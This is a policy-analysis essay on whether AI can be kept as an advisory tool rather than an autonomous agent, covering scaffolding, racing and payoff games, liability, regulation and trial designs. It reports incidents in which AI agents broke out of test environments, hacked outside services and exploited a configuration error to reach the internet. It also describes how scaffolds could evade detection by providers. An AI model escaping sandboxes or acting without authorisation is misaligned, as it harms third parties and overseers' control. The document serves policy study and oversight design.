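A programmer could turn even a perfect Predictor into an agent with a short scaffold. To repair a broken website, the scaffold prompts an ordinary language model for 100 commands that might help. For each command, it queries the Predictor for the probability that the site will be working in an hour if the command runs. It runs the command with the highest probability, adds the result to the next set of queries and repeats.

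The Predictor has no goal here and only answers questions. But the whole system is an agent, just as Drexler's services could become one when software connected them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this, and their argument doesn't cover the safety of such agents.

The scaffold also makes the Predictor's errors matter more. Suppose each of the 100 commands has a 50% chance of working, and the Predictor estimates this correctly for 99 of them but gives the last one a 95% chance. The scaffold always picks the command with the highest estimate, so it will run that one. An adviser that is right about 99% of the options can so become an agent that acts on a mistake every time. A person who took the top suggestion without checking would do the same, but one who read the command first might notice that it deletes the customer database.

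A company that offers the Predictor over the internet could detect and block a customer who asks thousands of similar questions. It could not stop someone who had their own copy. The Predictor's lack of goals protects people from the Predictor itself, but it doesn't prevent anyone from using it to build agents.

### Would it be outcompeted?

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a system without goals would lose to rivals that can run experiments, look things up and adapt. They reply that people or ordinary code can do these things for the Predictor and pass the results back. Auditors can then read the goals and rules in the code, whereas a conventional agent's goals may be hidden in its model.

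Whether the result is still tool AI depends on what the code does. If the code searches a database, runs a simulation and gives a person the answer, the system is an adviser with something like Karnofsky's short list of harmless actions. If the code repairs the website without asking anyone, the system is an agent, even if it is safer than most. The reply therefore answers part of the objection by allowing agents. It is a good argument for building agents this way, but it doesn't show that developers would be content with advisers.

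The ban on learning from the effects of its own answers could also put the Predictor at a disadvantage. A rival's robot arm could learn from a failed grip within minutes, while the Predictor could learn from a record of that failure only in its next round of training. Bengio and colleagues accept this restriction because training the Predictor on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure to influence the world. They don't estimate how much the restriction would reduce the Predictor's ability.

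Developers might find it easier to adopt the Predictor as a guardrail for the agents they already have. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check actions, though that model isn't trained the way Bengio and colleagues propose. A company that replaced it with a more honest model would keep its agents and lose only the time spent on checks and the actions the new model blocked.

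## Would a developer gain by breaking ranks, and could rules prevent it?

A developer content to sell only advisers won't stay that way for long if rivals' agents take its customers. Whether it starts selling agents depends largely on how much it gains by selling them first, how much it loses if a rival does so first, and what share of the damage caused by its agents it has to pay for.

### A game with two developers

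Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both sell only tools. A developer that sells agents while its rival sells tools earns an extra 1, because some customers prefer agents, and the rival earns 2 less. If both sell agents, neither has an advantage and their earnings return to 3. But anyone who sells agents also bears a private cost, *d*, for accidents, lawsuits and insurance. One developer's earnings are then:

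| | Rival sells tools | Rival sells agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Sells tools** | 3 | 1 |
| **Sells agents** | 4 − *d* | 3 − *d* |

What happens depends on the size of *d*.

| *d* | Switching first earns (staying earns 3) | Following a rival earns (staying earns 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | Both switch |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Either arrangement lasts |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Both sell tools |

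Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by switching to agents when *d* is below 1 and by selling tools when *d* is above 2. When *d* is below 1, both developers therefore end up selling agents. At *d* = 0.5, each earns 2.5 instead of the 3 it would have earned if both had stuck to tools.

When *d* is between 1 and 2, neither developer wants to switch to agents first, but neither wants to be left behind, so tool AI and a market full of agents are both stable equilibria. A developer will switch if it thinks the chance of its rival switching is greater than *d* − 1. At *d* = 1.9 it would have to be 90% sure, but at *d* = 1.1 a 10% suspicion is enough, so a rumour could end tool AI even if both developers wanted to keep it.

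The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one breaks ranks. If each of ten developers has a 5% chance per year of deciding that agents are worth the risk, and they decide independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one switches within a year.

The game also explains why people who worry about agents often want stricter liability. Only costs that the developer pays count towards *d*. Suppose each developer's agents cause 2.5 in damage, but strangers bear 2 of it. Then *d* is 0.5 and both developers switch. If courts made the developers pay for all the damage, *d* would be 2.5 and both would stay with tools.

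### Racing with less care

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher contest than a market, where a developer that comes second still earns something. In the model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much teams dislike a rival winning.

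Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by 0.2. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can overtake by taking slightly less than *s* − 0.2, and it then wins safely with probability of about *s* − 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, where *e* is how much each team minds the other's success. The follower therefore holds back only if *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*. If the teams are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the leader can't take more care than 0.2 without prompting the follower to overtake, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If they mind each other's success much less (*e* = 0.25), the leader can raise its care to 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

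Human approval is a precaution that slows a team down, so based on the model, teams in a close race between enemies would likely drop it. The model probably fits a race for military supremacy better than the market for refund software, where coming second is still worthwhile.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see how close its rival is can tell how much caution it must give up to stay ahead. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI said it would publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help establish a shared measure of AI progress. In the race model, that could increase the danger. But teams in the model have no way to check how careful their rivals are. Anthropic's chief executive,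 Dario Amodei, proposed a way to check in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. The first step of his plan would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A developer could then promise to be careful as long as its rivals were, and find out if they weren't.

### Is the switch inevitable?

Gwern, who calls reliance on tools highly unstable, accepts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that regulation and fear of disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". In the game, this pressure is the extra 1 that a developer earns by switching first. It can exist forever without anyone switching, as long as *d* stays high enough.

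*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to expect the pressure to grow. As AI makes other mental work cheaper, automating the tasks that still need people, such as approval, becomes more valuable.

The startup Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, makes a stronger claim in its 2025 essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written*. It argues that people have little control over which technologies appear. Inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, which suggests that a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist, whoever is working on it. Mechanize expects AI that fully replaces workers to be more competitive than AI that only assists them, so it thinks somebody will build it. The company wants to automate all work and would benefit if customers and investors believed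 its argument.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that stopping one inventor doesn't stop an invention. It is weaker evidence about whether people will use the invention. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys about two decades later, yet there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. Many countries ban human cloning, but there was also little to gain from it, since few people want a clone and no country falls behind its rivals without them. AI agents are different because almost every business could use them.

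Restraint has a mixed record when there is more to gain by breaking it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer has worked much better, partly because manufacturers had substitutes and partly because violations can be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Tool AI could be a substitute for agents in some jobs, but there is no equivalent of air monitoring to detect an agent running on somebody's computer.

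Businesses may also be moving towards autonomy more slowly than these arguments suggest. According to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), economists at the corporate card company Ramp compared AI use across the week to look for agents working without supervision. Agents can work through weekends, so a shift to autonomy should have raised the weekend share of AI use. Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work. But the data don't measure how closely employees supervise it. An agent that an employee starts on Tuesday morning and ignores until the evening looks the same in the data as an assistant the employee consults all day.

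### What developers did in 2026

The leading developers already sell agents, so there has been no test of whether any of them would be the first to abandon tool AI. But in 2026 several of them faced a similar decision and slowed down for safety while their rivals carried on.

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had weakened this promise so that it would no longer have to pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer in the game would do the same if it thought a rival would take advantage of its restraint.

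During the summer, AI agents at several companies got into real computer systems without authorisation. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These organisations bore some of the harm from agents they had not chosen to use.

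OpenAI said in August that higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped some training for two weeks that month, though work on products for customers continued. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September. It also stopped letting them use tools in its own research, which in effect limited them to writing text.

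OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Nearly two months later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it promoted as its best model for complicated professional projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

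OpenAI was trying to make its agents safe enough to use, not to replace them with advisers. Geneticists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They resumed under safety rules soon afterwards, and genetic engineering became a large industry. The pauses of 2026 suggest that *d* can be large enough to delay an unsafe agent, but not that it is large enough to make a developer give agents up.

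OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but there is little sign of this in its customer numbers. Ramp's index tracks which American businesses pay for AI, and Kharazian, in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, reports that the share paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points in September, to 40.6%. Anthropic's share rose by 0.25 points, to 43.8%. In October OpenAI's share was flat and Anthropic's rose by another point, according to Freedom Bunker. These monthly figures can't isolate the effect of an 11-day pause, and customers had little reason to leave, because the products they were paying for still worked. A company that withdrew its agents and sold only advice would be asking much more of its customers, and it could lose them quickly, since businesses are finding it easier to switch between models, according to Kharazian.

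Rivals didn't all stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but it may well have planned to release them anyway. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic, by contrast, postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of that lead, and a six-week delay nearly half.

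Anthropic made this decision without any promise from its rivals to do the same, nine months after weakening its own promise. The simple game doesn't predict that and may leave something out. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that caution has commercial benefits as well as costs. Anthropic asks people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practices. In the game, a toolmaker would attract better staff and so lose less than 2 when its rival sells agents. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

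### Could developers agree to hold back?

When *d* is between 1 and 2, two developers who sell agents could both earn more by returning to tools, but only if they moved together. The obvious solution is an agreement, which would also need a way to punish cheating when *d* is below 1.

In the United States, that agreement might be illegal. Six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and the heads of three rival companies publicly agreed, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs did not object to each company slowing down by itself. They also cited a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure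 not to unilaterally slow". The staff gave this pressure as a reason for governments to act, but the plaintiffs treat the statement as a sign that coordination had already begun.

American antitrust officials have mostly said that existing law allows companies to work together on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 cybersecurity guidance they cite covers technical information, such as how to recognise an attack. It doesn't clearly protect agreements about the pace of development, model capabilities or release dates. An agreement to sell only advisory AI would restrict what customers could buy, so it looks even riskier than an agreement to share safety research.

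A law that applied to everyone would avoid this problem, and both Amodei and OpenAI now want common rules. Amodei would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks after his first essay, although the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than startups. A $10 million audit would be a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue but would bankrupt many small ones. The government could pay for audits of small companies or exempt less capable models, but people could use an exemption to build agents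 from small models.

None of these proposals would limit developers to tool AI. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, with perplexity as the main measure. That is nearly the opposite of limiting developers to tool AI, because connecting a model to a scaffold makes it an agent without changing its perplexity.

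Amodei's proposed waiting period is the closest thing to a limit on autonomy. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, while people studied the new model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. The rule works like an approval step in AI research, where Drexler thought AI services could run without waiting for people. But it doesn't restrict agents' other work, and they can return to research after the wait.

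### Making developers pay

Liability could preserve tool AI by making agents more expensive to sell, but it also applies to tools. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on its website, which only gave advice, misinformed him about a discounted fare. Liability therefore discourages developers from switching to agents only to the extent that they have to pay more for an agent's mistakes than for a tool's.

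The European Union's revised rules on defective products, which member states must adopt by December 2026, explicitly cover software, including AI. Under these rules, a person injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. But the rules compensate only individuals and don't cover purely financial losses. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company would have to rely on other laws.

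Amodei wants to keep ordinary civil liability alongside new AI rules. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for damage caused by their negligence, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Aguirre would go further for AGI and make its developers liable even if they had been careful, which would raise *d* for the systems he wants to prevent. Tools would face lighter rules.

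Liability might still not be enough, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion sells an agent with a 1% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $500 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would help with ordinary accidents, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe this large. Liability is therefore least effective against the disasters that worry Aguirre most, which is a reason to add rules that apply before anything goes wrong.

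Liability rules can also leave an AI a tool in name only. If responsibility passes to whoever clicks "yes", a developer has a good reason to keep an approval step but no reason to make it effective. A clerk who approves 400 refunds a day would then be there mainly to take the blame. To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether she had enough time and information to say no.

Even perfect liability wouldn't always favour tools. The game fixes prices, but in a real market developers could charge more for agents to cover the damage, and customers who valued agents highly enough would still buy them. If agents did $2 of damage per job and were worth $5 more than advice, developers could pay for all the damage and still sell them. Many economists would regard that as a good outcome. Someone who has other reasons for wanting people to keep making the decisions would need a rule that doesn't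 depend on price.

### What would a rule have to detect?

A fine works only if the authorities can catch developers who break the rule. Suppose *d* is 0.5, so both developers want to sell agents. The expected fine has to exceed 1.5 to make tools the better choice even when a rival has already switched to agents. A fine of about 1.7 is enough if inspectors catch nine offenders in ten, but it has to be more than 15 if they catch only one in ten. That is five times what either developer earns, and a court would struggle to collect it.

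Very large training runs are the easiest thing to detect because they need a data centre full of specialised chips. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre supports caps on computing power, enforced partly by security features built into the chips. He has suggested a limit of 10²⁷ calculations for training a model. But a cap on computing limits how capable a model is, not how people use it, so it would restrict a brilliant adviser but not a mediocre agent. It would serve Aguirre's main aim of preventing AGI, but it wouldn't keep people in charge of ordinary work.

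A fixed cap on computing also gets weaker over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that training methods improve about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could do within the cap what would once have taken 27 times as much computing. They also estimate, conservatively, that the cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold each year. Something that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, and inspectors would have far more data centres to visit. Regulators could lower the cap, but they would eventually be regulating computers that people use for many other things.

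To limit autonomy itself, a rule would have to cover how people use models. A company that offers a model over the internet can see the requests it receives. Hundreds of requests in a row, each containing the result of the previous command and arriving faster than anyone could read, probably come from an agent. But a scaffold can slow its requests or spread them across many accounts, and some people have good reasons to send requests automatically, such as translating 10,000 product descriptions. Suppose 1% of a provider's 10 million daily sessions are forbidden agents. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions will flag 95,000 forbidden sessions and 99,000 permitted ones each day.

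Nobody can monitor requests to a model that runs on the user's own computer. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by roughly four months. If a law stopped companies from offering agents but did not cover downloadable models, people could still build agents nearly as good as the banned ones. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful models for this reason, although his immediate concern is that users can remove a model's safeguards. The restriction would work only for future models, since nobody can recall the copies people already have. It would also have to apply in every country with a developer able to make such models.

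An alternative is to regulate the points where an agent's actions take effect. A bank could refuse large transfers without proof that a person authorised them, and an app store could require a named person to sign each release. Licensing works similarly, because a hospital or an airline that loses its licence has to stop operating, and inspectors can ask to see its records. These rules don't require anyone to detect a scaffold. An agent could still impersonate a person, which Aguirre wants to restrict by law, or a person could let it use their signature. But a large company would find it hard to do either thousands of times a day without an employee noticing and reporting it.

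Whether evasion matters much depends on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop competition from forcing businesses to replace advisers with agents, a rule that most large companies obey may be enough, because a hobbyist with an illegal agent won't put a bank out of business. Tax laws similarly work despite some cheating. But a single evasion could defeat a rule meant to ensure that nobody ever runs a catastrophically dangerous agent.

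### Laws that keep a person in charge

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. For uses it classes as high-risk, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan, developers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, and some of them to August 2028.

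The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. This requirement alone wouldn't stop an employer from letting an AI system reject job applicants by itself, provided a trained person was monitoring it and could intervene. The Act is stricter only about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Most work by coding and research agents isn't on the high-risk list. For the most capable general models, autonomy and access to tools are factors in deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but the Act doesn't limit either.

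An older European law comes closer to requiring tool AI. Under data protection rules that took effect in 2018, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommends, but the EU's highest court made that harder in 2023. It held that when a German credit agency calculated a score for a bank, producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it, even though the agency only advised the bank, which formally made the decision.

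Regulators could test this influence directly, as Anthropic did when it slipped dangerous commands into its testers' approval requests. An inspector could plant errors in the loan applications that a bank's staff review, much as airport authorities send test weapons through security. If the staff missed most of the errors, the regulator could require more time for each case or stop counting their approval as human review. This would cost much less than hunting for hidden agents, but it works only for organisations that let inspectors in.

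Governments have found it easier to limit autonomy for particular actions. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was not legally binding, but both countries had strong reasons of their own to follow it. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026 that would restrict autonomous weapons and ban those whose effects people can't predict. Armies have much more to gain by letting drones choose targets than by letting a computer start a nuclear war, so such a treaty would be harder to agree on and enforce.

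Axios reports that in November Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Governments could support that principle and still disagree about tool AI, because "control" could mean that a person approves every important action or only that someone could switch the system off.

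## How could the question be tested?

Most trials of AI advice use tasks that take minutes, and most tests of agents on long tasks don't include people with AI advisers. Neither kind of study can show how the captured share changes with task length, which is the point on which the two sides disagree most.

### Two predictions

If advice is enough, the captured share should stay high as tasks lengthen from an hour to several weeks, and as better models replace older ones. If long tasks need an AI that acts for itself, the share should fall in both cases. With invented numbers, the two predictions might look like this:

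| | One-hour tasks | Three-week tasks | Three-week tasks, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is enough | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Long tasks need autonomy | 90% | 50% | 20% |

Even if the share fell from 300% to 95%, advice would still nearly match agents. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on a threshold, such as 80% on three-week tasks.

They would also have to agree on how to account for time. Quality within a generous deadline is a reasonable measure for cancer research, but a refund department would care more about output per week.

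The strongest evidence against tool AI would be that people advised by it get only a small share of an agent's gain on the tasks that suit it best, where a plan is hard to find but easy to communicate and use. Karnofsky's argument would be much weaker, for example, if chemists with a good adviser and plenty of time captured only 30% of an agent's gain in designing molecules. It would count heavily against Gwern's view if advised people captured 90% of the gain on three weeks of debugging, with their time counted, and did so again a year later with a better model.

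One existing result slightly favours keeping people involved. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, experts who used agents as assistants scored about as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. But a hard task isn't necessarily a long one, and these experts used agents rather than purely advisory AI.

### A trial with four arms

A direct test would give the same tasks to four groups. Three would have the same AI model, and the fourth would have no AI. Each task would require between an hour and several weeks of skilled work.

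| Arm | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Nothing | Everything |
| People with an adviser | Answers questions and proposes plans | Decides and carries out every step |
| Agent with approval steps | Carries out the work | Approves the plan and each consequential action |
| Agent reviewed at the end | Carries out the work | Accepts or rejects the finished result |

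The adviser should be able to read files and run calculations on an isolated computer. Otherwise the trial would mostly measure the effect of chores like installing software.

Graders would score the last arm's work both before and after the final review. The first score measures the agent's performance alone, which is needed to calculate the captured share, and the difference between the two shows whether the reviewer caught anything. Comparing the two agent arms shows the drawbacks of the approval steps and what they prevent.

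The trial would measure quality, elapsed time, total cost and serious errors. Elapsed time has to include the hours the agent spends waiting for human approval, including overnight. The researchers would need to define serious errors in advance, for example as deleting data, leaking a secret or reporting a false result as true. Participants will know whether they are using AI, but graders can score the work without being told.

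Approval steps also need checking, because if reviewers approve everything, the third arm becomes the same as the fourth in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting proposals with serious mistakes, which the software blocks before they do damage. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the number of compulsory human checks divided by the number of consequential decisions. An agent that makes 40 such decisions and must stop for a human check on 10 of them has a rate of 25%. Reporting this rate would make it easier to compare trials that all claim to have "a human in the loop".

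### How many tasks would it take?

Suppose one arm succeeds on 70% of tasks and another on 80%. The usual formula for the number of tasks each arm needs is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms, so that a trial of two equally good arms would report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks per arm.

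That is manageable for one-hour tasks. If each task takes a 40-hour week, an arm of people working alone needs 11,600 hours. At $100 an hour, midway between the $50 and $150 that METR has paid developers, this costs about $1.2 million. The adviser arm might cost nearly as much in wages. If each AI run also used the $3,000 that Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents for model use, the three AI arms would add $2.6 million. The total would be about $5 million, excluding pay for reviewers and graders. Three-week tasks would triple the wages.

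Using the same tasks in every arm would make the trial much cheaper. Tasks vary widely in difficulty, so if each arm had different tasks, one might do better just because it got easier ones. Suppose advised people succeed on 15% of tasks where unaided people fail, and fail on 5% where unaided people succeed. Detecting that difference of 10 percentage points would take about 150 shared tasks, instead of 290 per arm if the tasks were different. Each task would need different people in each arm, because anyone who had already done it would have an advantage the second time.

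Researchers can also have each participant work in every arm of a trial. In the trial of GPT-5.4, Wu and colleagues got 606 answers from 101 doctors this way. They could compare each doctor's answers across the three arms, so no arm could do better just because it had better doctors. If each task took a week, though, six answers from each participant would take six weeks, and participants might use what they had learned from the AI when working without it.

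Estimating the captured share takes more data than detecting a difference, because the share is a ratio of two uncertain gains. Suppose people alone succeed on 50% of tasks, advised people on 70% and the agent on 80%. Advice then captures 20 of the agent's 30 percentage points of gain, or 67%. With 290 different tasks in each arm, the 95% range would run from roughly 45% to 88%, and halving that range would take four times as many tasks. A trial of ordinary size could probably show whether advice captures nearly all of the gain or hardly any, but not whether the share had fallen from 80% to 65%.

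In this example, the people-alone arm contributes least to the uncertainty. Cutting it to 100 tasks widens the range only slightly, to between 44% and 90%. This helps because people increasingly refuse to work without AI. One developer in METR's second experiment completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and giving developers fixed tasks instead of letting them choose their own. Fixed tasks would suit a four-arm trial, but few developers would want to spend three weeks on a task without AI.

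*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports several other practical problems, based on interviews with 16 experts who had run trials of this kind. Participants without AI can cheat by using it on another device. Companies sometimes change a model during a study without telling the researchers, so the trial would need a guarantee that the model will stay the same for several months, which companies may not want to give.

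To find out what happens when models improve, the researchers would have to run the trial again. They could reuse the results from people working alone if the tasks stayed secret, but they would need new participants for the adviser arm. This is a big disadvantage compared with an automatic benchmark, which anyone can rerun on a new model overnight.

### Scoring people and AI together

Researchers could base part of the design on "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) propose these evaluations in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*.

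Their method treats the team a bit like a factory. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, performance *Y* depends on the amount of computing *K* and the minutes of human time *L*:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*).

Setting *K* to zero gives the score of people alone, and setting *L* to zero gives the score of the AI alone. Researchers can also work out how much each extra minute of human time adds to the score. Suppose an AI scores 60 alone, 72 with ten minutes of human help and 75 with an hour. The first ten minutes add 12 points and the next fifty add only 3, so an office with many such jobs should give each a little help rather than give a few of them an hour.

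But *L* measures how many minutes a person spends, not how she spends them. She could spend ten minutes choosing the plan or answering an agent's questions about file names, and she would be making the important decisions only in the first case. A test of tool AI therefore has to fix who makes the important decisions as well as how long people spend. The Stanford lab's own centaur evaluations are still in preparation.

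Cost is one reason such evaluations are rare. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing the AI alone first, then with simulated people, and with real people only when a system is close to release. It warns that simulated people probably underrepresent fatigue and human biases. Underrepresenting fatigue is especially a problem when testing approval steps, because a simulated reviewer may read the four-hundredth request as carefully as the first.

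In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show how researchers can vary human involvement while keeping the tasks the same. They ran GPT-4.1 as an agent on 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 play the human.

| Success rate | Agent alone | Simulated person works as an equal partner | Simulated person volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
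| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

These gains come partly from the test's design, because many tasks give the simulated person information that the agent needs. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and a stronger agent might need less help. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained almost nothing from the simulated person, so an AI has to be fairly capable before it can use help.

The results also show the advantage of reusing the same tasks in each setting. Switching from the partner to the person who volunteered information turned 27 failures into successes but 13 successes into failures. If the switch made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. If each setting had used a different set of 145 tasks, with the same success rates, the corresponding figure would be about 9%, and most researchers would have called the result inconclusive.

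For long research projects, it may be most useful to vary when people give direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that creates tests for other AI systems with different amounts of human help. People can comment briefly on the agent's proposal, or write a detailed specification and choose what the agent reads. At the highest level of help, they also look at the results of a round and tell the agent what to do next. A similar design could test whether half an hour of direction each day would have saved the two AI-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues rejected.

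Any of these methods should measure the cost of human help as well as its benefits. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelancing company Upwork in which agents completed between 4% and 68% of simple jobs without help. Expert feedback raised their completion rates but took much more time, so a business could easily lose money even if the work improved.

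### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control changes who can use agents. If a similar group isn't affected, comparing the two groups can show how much difference autonomy made. This is much cheaper than paying people to work for three weeks, but something else usually changes at the same time.

The most direct example is OpenAI's pause of agent features in September 2026, which in effect turned its most capable models into advisers for its own research. A researcher with access to the company's records could compare teams that had relied on agents with teams that had mainly asked models for advice. If output fell by 20% in the first group and 5% in the second, the loss from the pause would be about 15 percentage points. The main confounder is the security problem that caused the pause, because fixing it may have taken staff away from the teams that used agents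 most. A short pause could also make agents look less valuable than they are, since people can put off work they would have delegated to agents.

When a state permits AI to practise autonomously, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, researchers can compare it with a state that doesn't. They could follow patients taking the same drugs in Utah and a neighbouring state, before and after the trial began, and count missed doses and hospital visits. The main confounder is that patients who choose an AI service may be younger or healthier than those who don't. Comparing all eligible patients, including those who never used the AI, avoids this problem but makes the effect harder to detect. If 5% of patients used it and each missed ten fewer doses a year, the average number of missed doses per eligible patient would fall by only half a dose a year.

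A price change shows how much more customers value autonomy than advice. Suppose a company doubles the price of its agents but keeps the price of its chat assistant the same. Customers whose annual contracts expire in the following month face the new price, and those with longer left on their contracts are the comparison group. If most customers who face the new price go back to the assistant, autonomy wasn't worth much more to them than advice. The main confounder would be a rival's new model, because customers whose contracts have expired can switch to it more easily.

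Companies could get better evidence by releasing agents to some customers before others. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often do this anyway because they can't serve everyone at once. If a company chose the order at random, the customers still waiting would form an almost perfect comparison group. The study would partly measure customers' enthusiasm if volunteers went first.

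### What no test of tasks can reach

Even a perfect trial would provide little evidence about the economy as a whole. If one law firm drafts contracts twice as fast, it can take customers from its rivals, but if every firm does, clients may not need twice as many contracts. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains found in individual studies weren't yet showing up in national statistics. In March 2026 he wrote that newly revised figures showed signs of them. But those statistics combine all uses of AI, so they can't show how much of any gain came from agents.

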